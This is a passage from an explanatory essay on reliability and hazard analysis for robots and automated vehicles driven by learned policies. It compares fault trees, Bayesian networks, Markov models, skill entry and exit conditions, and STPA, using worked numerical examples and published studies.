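To use a dynamic fault tree, the analyst needs failure rates over time and dormancy factors, which hardware suppliers can often provide. Branches that share a spare can't be analysed separately, because the spare can serve only one of them. If both need it at once, the tree doesn't determine which one gets it. Retraining the policy makes its numbers out of date, as in an ordinary tree, but the gates for relays and scanners stay valid. Dynamic trees are mainly useful for the hardware around the policy, because a policy error lasts perhaps a second and leaves nothing to repair.

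### When events have levels or depend on conditions

Glare is rarely all or nothing. Suppose it partly spoils the image in 1 percent of the arm's encounters:

| Glare | Share of encounters | Policy errs | Monitor misses | Strikes per million such encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Partial | 1% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 15.5 |
| Full | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1,010 |

The weighted average is 1.76 strikes per million encounters. An analyst who modeled glare as a single yes-or-no event would get 1.61 by counting partial glare as no glare, or 11.7 by counting it as full glare. Pitale and colleagues object to using fault trees for neural networks partly because of such thresholds, and the objection has some merit here.

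A **Bayesian network** can represent all three levels. Each node in this diagram is a quantity with two or more levels, and arrows lead from each quantity to those that depend on it, without forming cycles. Every node has a table of probabilities for its levels, given the levels of the nodes that point to it, like the tables the arm's suppliers sent the installer. Arshadizadeh and colleagues' vehicles used a Bayesian network while driving, but an analyst can also use one at the design stage.

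Any fault tree converts into a Bayesian network. A basic event becomes a node without incoming arrows, and a gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. The analyst can then change those numbers, as Gansch and colleagues did for a car that combines two sensors:

| First sensor | Second sensor | Car misses the object: AND gate | Car misses the object: softened gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses | misses | 1 | 0.95 |
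| misses | detects | 0 | 0.0001 |
| detects | misses | 0 | 0.0001 |
| detects | detects | 0 | 0 |

The model uses a probabilistic gate instead of a deterministic one because it describes objects in an image, not pixels, and at the object level a fault doesn't always spread the same way.

An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. For instance, under the original probabilities, if the arm strikes, there is a 63 percent chance that full glare was present. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converted fault trees for self-driving cars into such networks. In one case study, bad weather and hidden objects contributed most to missed objects, with posterior probabilities of 46 and 59 percent.

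A model can predict the effect of a design change only if its arrows run from cause to effect. In another constructed example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera-based detector misses 8.2 percent of objects in dark images, 5.3 percent in medium ones and 4.8 percent in bright ones. These rates don't show what brightening the images would do, because bright images mostly come from sunny days, when objects are easier to detect anyway. If the weather stayed the same, making every image bright would give a miss rate of 5.9 percent, and making every image medium would give 5.1 percent. The safety measures in the example change only some of the images. The measure that brightens images raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while the one that shifts them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 percent.

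### A network for a production car

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away from the road. They use fault trees early in development but find them too limited later, mainly because the events are binary. Their examples use simplified numbers.

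In one example, another vehicle sticks partly into the car's lane. Radar, lidar and camera each have their own neural network, and the car brakes when two of the three detect the vehicle. Each channel has a node for the distance at which it detects the vehicle. If the node used a pass/fail distance threshold instead, a slightly late detection would count as a total failure, even though the car might still stop or hit the vehicle at a lower speed. Other nodes represent the car's speed, the vehicle's angle and type, the braking delay, the speed of any collision and the resulting injury.

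A computer then draws 100,000 random cases from the network, which give 5.6 ± 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters of this kind. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, compared with 0.15 for human drivers in all situations. In the simulated cases, the car's own speed mattered most, so the designers limited how much faster it may drive than the neighbouring lane.

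As with the arm, measuring the parts separately takes far fewer tests. Werling and colleagues estimate that if three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, the probability that at least two miss in the same encounter is 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The full network does not assume independence and includes shared causes, such as a stationary object that both radar and lidar fail to distinguish from the background.

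Finding those causes takes well-planned experiments. In a simulated example, engineers varied four factors one at a time in 100 tests and concluded that two of them affected the detection distance. They then tried all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each, and found that the other vehicle's angle also affected it. They had missed this earlier because they had tested the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect.

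A Bayesian network takes a lot of work to build because engineers have to fill in its probability tables. If a node depends on three others, each with three levels, its table needs probabilities for 27 combinations, some of them rare. But engineers can estimate each table from a different data set and reuse parts of the network in other scenarios. Retraining a component invalidates its tables but not those for weather and traffic.

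BMW's engineers record sensor data from their track tests, so they can run new software on the old recordings without repeating the tests. This works for a detector because its output doesn't affect what the sensors record. A new policy for the arm would have moved it differently, so the camera would have recorded different images.

### When the robot's actions change its later inputs

Neither a fault tree nor a Bayesian network can contain the loop from image to movement and back to image. An analyst can copy a Bayesian network for each moment, but a long encounter then needs many copies. If the analyst cuts the loop instead, the model leaves out how a small error can lead to a larger one and how the policy can correct itself.

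A **Markov model** keeps both. It consists of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and the system may return to an earlier state. In an invented model of the arm, the policy drifts off course in 2 percent of encounters. At every step after that, the arm returns to its course with probability 0.2, enters occupied space with probability 0.2, or stays off course with probability 0.6. The probability that it enters occupied space before it returns is

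0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5,

so P is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 as before. Now suppose a retrained policy drifts just as rarely but returns with a probability of only 0.05 per step. P rises to 0.016, and the risk of a strike rises from 1.61 to 1.97 in a million. A test on recorded images might show only that the policy starts to drift as often as before.

If testers estimate P by counting outcomes in real encounters, the estimate already includes the effects of the loop, and an ordinary fault tree is enough. The Markov model helps when they want to predict P for conditions they haven't tested, such as longer encounters.

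The model assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the arm got there. Suppose black gloves cause half of the drifts and the policy never recovers from those, while it returns with probability 0.4 per step from the rest. The average return probability is still 0.2 when a drift begins, but P is 0.0133 instead of 0.01. Splitting "off course" into two states, one for drifts caused by black gloves and one for the rest, corrects this.

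**Probabilistic model checking** gives exact answers from such a model. The engineer writes a question in a formal language, for example how likely the arm is to enter occupied space within 20 steps, and a program such as PRISM calculates the answer over all possible paths, so rare events don't require millions of simulated runs. If the model leaves a choice open, such as when the worker reaches in, the program can calculate the worst case over all choices. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026) reviews 95 papers and recommends extending classical risk methods with this technique, among others.

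The answers are exact only for the model. A camera image has far too many possible values to serve as a state, so the modeler has to choose a few states that capture what matters. Combining components by running them side by side multiplies their numbers of states, so ten components with three states each have 59,049 combined states. The transition probabilities have to come from runs in which the robot acts on its own outputs, in reality or in a simulator. Retraining the policy invalidates every probability that depends on it.

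### Learned skills run in sequence

Long tasks have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the invented dishwasher robot has five learned skills: open the door, pull out the rack, grasp a plate, lift it and put it away. If each works 95 percent of the time, multiplying the five success rates gives an estimate of 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, for the whole sequence.

That is right only if each skill leaves the next one in a state where it worked 95 percent of the time in tests. Suppose that one success in ten leaves the next skill with an unfamiliar start, such as a half-open door, from which skills work 40 percent of the time. Every skill after the first then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, and the sequence succeeds 61 percent of the time.

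Dependence between failures can also make a task more likely to succeed. If all five skills fail in the same 5 percent of runs, perhaps because the kitchen is dark, the sequence succeeds 95 percent of the time. The task fails if any skill fails, which is an OR gate, and a shared cause makes the output of an OR gate less likely than independent failures would. It makes the output of an AND gate, such as the one over the arm's safeguards, more likely.

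In 2021 Cyrus Neary and colleagues proposed a form of compositional reinforcement learning that specifies the handover between skills. Each skill has an entry condition, the set of states it may start from, and an exit condition, the set of states it must reach. The method uses a Markov model of the whole task to calculate how reliable each skill must be. For example, if a task requires five skills in a row, each must succeed about 99 percent of the time for the whole task to succeed 95 percent of the time. Developers then train and test the skills separately. Neary and colleagues prove that the whole task meets its target if every skill reaches its exit condition with the required probability whenever its entry condition holds. If a skill falls short, the method searches for another way to divide the target among the skills.

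These conditions work like the contracts from which Bozzano and colleagues generated fault trees. If a retrained skill still meets its conditions, the other skills don't need retesting. The conditions are hard to test because "whenever" covers every allowed starting state, while tests usually give an average over many. An average of 95 percent can hide a starting state, such as a half-open door, from which the skill works 40 percent of the time.

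Published results on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows five instructions in a row, allow a comparison with the simple product. ByteDance researchers reported these results for a policy called GR-1 in 2023:

| Instructions completed in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 94.9% | 89.6% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Product of the first result | 94.9% | 90.1% | 85.5% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
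| New scene | 85.4% | 71.2% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 40.1% |
| Product of the first result | 85.4% | 72.9% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 45.4% |

The product is four or five percentage points too high at the end of the chain. Each test had only 1,000 chains, so chance could explain part of the gap. In the familiar scene, the success rate on each instruction attempted fell from 94.9 percent for the first to 92.6 percent for the fifth. Newer policies score higher, but the comparison still shows that the product can be a fair first estimate. CALVIN is a favourable case because its training data come from people moving the arm freely and so include many different starting positions.

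Skills are harder to chain in assembly tasks. In 2021, Youngwoon Lee and colleagues found that earlier chaining methods failed to assemble furniture in simulation. The usual remedy was to train each skill to handle more starting states, but the range of states to cover grew with every skill in the chain. Lee's team instead trained each skill to finish in states from which the next one could start.

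### When harm occurs with nothing broken

Suppose the arm is carrying a heavy part when the worker reaches in. The scanner detects the worker, the brake engages at once, and the sudden stop throws the part out of the gripper onto the worker's hand. Every device has met its specification. The mistake is the requirement to stop as fast as possible whatever the arm is carrying, and more reliable scanners and brakes would not correct it.

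Nancy Leveson of MIT, who also ran the experiment on separately written programs with John Knight, developed **System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) for such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps, which for the arm might look like this:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is an injury to the worker. One hazard is that the arm or its load moves towards a hand.
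2. *Draw the control structure.* This shows who or what gives commands to the arm and what feedback comes back. It includes the worker and the people who set up the bench.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the kinds to look for: commands given when they should not be, omitted when needed, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong time or with the wrong content. "Full braking while the arm holds a loose load" is one.
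4. *Explain how each could happen.* The designers may not have thought of loads, or the braking system may have no information about what the gripper holds.

Leveson's first argument against relying on fault trees is that software does what its requirements specify, even if they are wrong. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) counts flawed requirements among the causes that fault trees overlook. As systems become more complex, more accidents come from interactions between parts that all work. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) therefore wants engineers to focus on enforcing limits on what the system does rather than on preventing failures.

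The argument is particularly strong for learned policies, which have no clear dividing line between working and broken and, when new, no failure history. An analyst who must still supply a probability may produce a precise figure that means little. STPA needs no probabilities, so engineers can use it before the robot exists. It might also have revealed that the retrained arm's movements were too fast to stop, because the analyst asks what would happen if a command were too fast, even if no one has seen that happen.

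The strongest practical evidence comes from *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a study for the FAA. About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods, and found real flaws that those teams had overlooked. Most of the participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX's automation more reliably than current practice.

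The evaluation was not a controlled experiment, and the view about the 737 MAX benefited from hindsight. Thomas also wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson. According to the report, a team needs an experienced facilitator, which usually means years of practice.

The main reply to Leveson is that STPA finds hazards but gives no probabilities. It could lead an analyst to the fast movements, but it could not show that they raise the risk from 1.61 to about 101 strikes per million encounters, or that a second scanner would then be nearly useless. An installer with a limited budget needs to know both. A fault tree can also include the heavy part once someone has thought of it. STPA does not guarantee a complete list either. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that it is hard to tell whether any method finds all causes without comparing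 its results with what goes wrong over a system's lifetime.

### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

The *STPA Handbook* reports many comparisons of STPA with fault trees and similar methods. Several are by STPA's developers. For example, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argue in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* that the standard safety assessment process for aircraft is of limited use for modern, complex systems.

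Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from a list of the ways each component can fail. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared the three methods. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to find software safety requirements, applying each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system).

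| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The students took longest with STPA, but they found about 45 percent more requirements per minute with it than with fault trees. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

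The first row sums to 100 percent, so it shows how the total output was divided among the methods, not what share of all the real hazards each one found. Each group submitted one joint list, so there were only three lists per method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and the experiment measured how many requirements they found, not how much risk each requirement would remove. Listing software requirements is also closer to what STPA is for than to what a fault tree is for. The result supports using STPA to look for hazards, but it is not evidence about which method estimates risk better.

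Retraining affects STPA less than it affects the other models. The list of dangerous commands stays largely valid, but the analyst has to review the explanations of why the policy might give them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents a variant called DeepSTPA that also covers decisions made during development. DeepSTPA found more hazards than plain STPA but took longer and was more complex. Joining two finished STPA analyses is harder than joining two fault trees, because the analyst has to examine the new interactions between the parts.

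### Combining the models

These models work well together. For the arm, an installer could use STPA to look for hazards, a fault tree for the scanner and brake, a Bayesian network for glare and gloves, and a Markov model for the policy's drift. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a commercial program, FaultTree+, that lets a Markov model replace a basic event. The replacement is safe only if the event shares no causes with the rest of the tree. If glare affects both the drift and the monitor, the installer must calculate the drift separately for each level of glare. Werling and colleagues recommend starting with a simple fault tree and adding detail as data arrive.

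| Sign that the tree doesn't fit | Model | Data needed | How parts combine | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fault tree | One probability per event | Through shared events and ports | Measure policy events again; look for new ones |
| The order of failures matters | Dynamic fault tree | Failure rates, dormancy factors | As above, but shared spares tie branches together | Same as for an ordinary tree |
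| Events have levels or depend on conditions | Bayesian network | A table for each node | Through tables; parts are reusable | Replace the policy's tables and check the monitor's |
| Actions change later inputs | Markov model | Transitions from a robot that acts on its own outputs | Side by side; states multiply | Measure the policy's transitions again |
| Learned skills run in sequence | Entry and exit conditions | Success from all permitted starts | Each exit must satisfy the next entry | Retest the changed skill |
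| Harm with nothing broken | STPA | Expert knowledge, no probabilities | Examine the new interactions | Review the explanations and any new commands |
| Several of these | STPA first, then a fault tree with other models inside it | Data for each model used | Keep shared causes visible between models | Recheck every part that depends on the policy |
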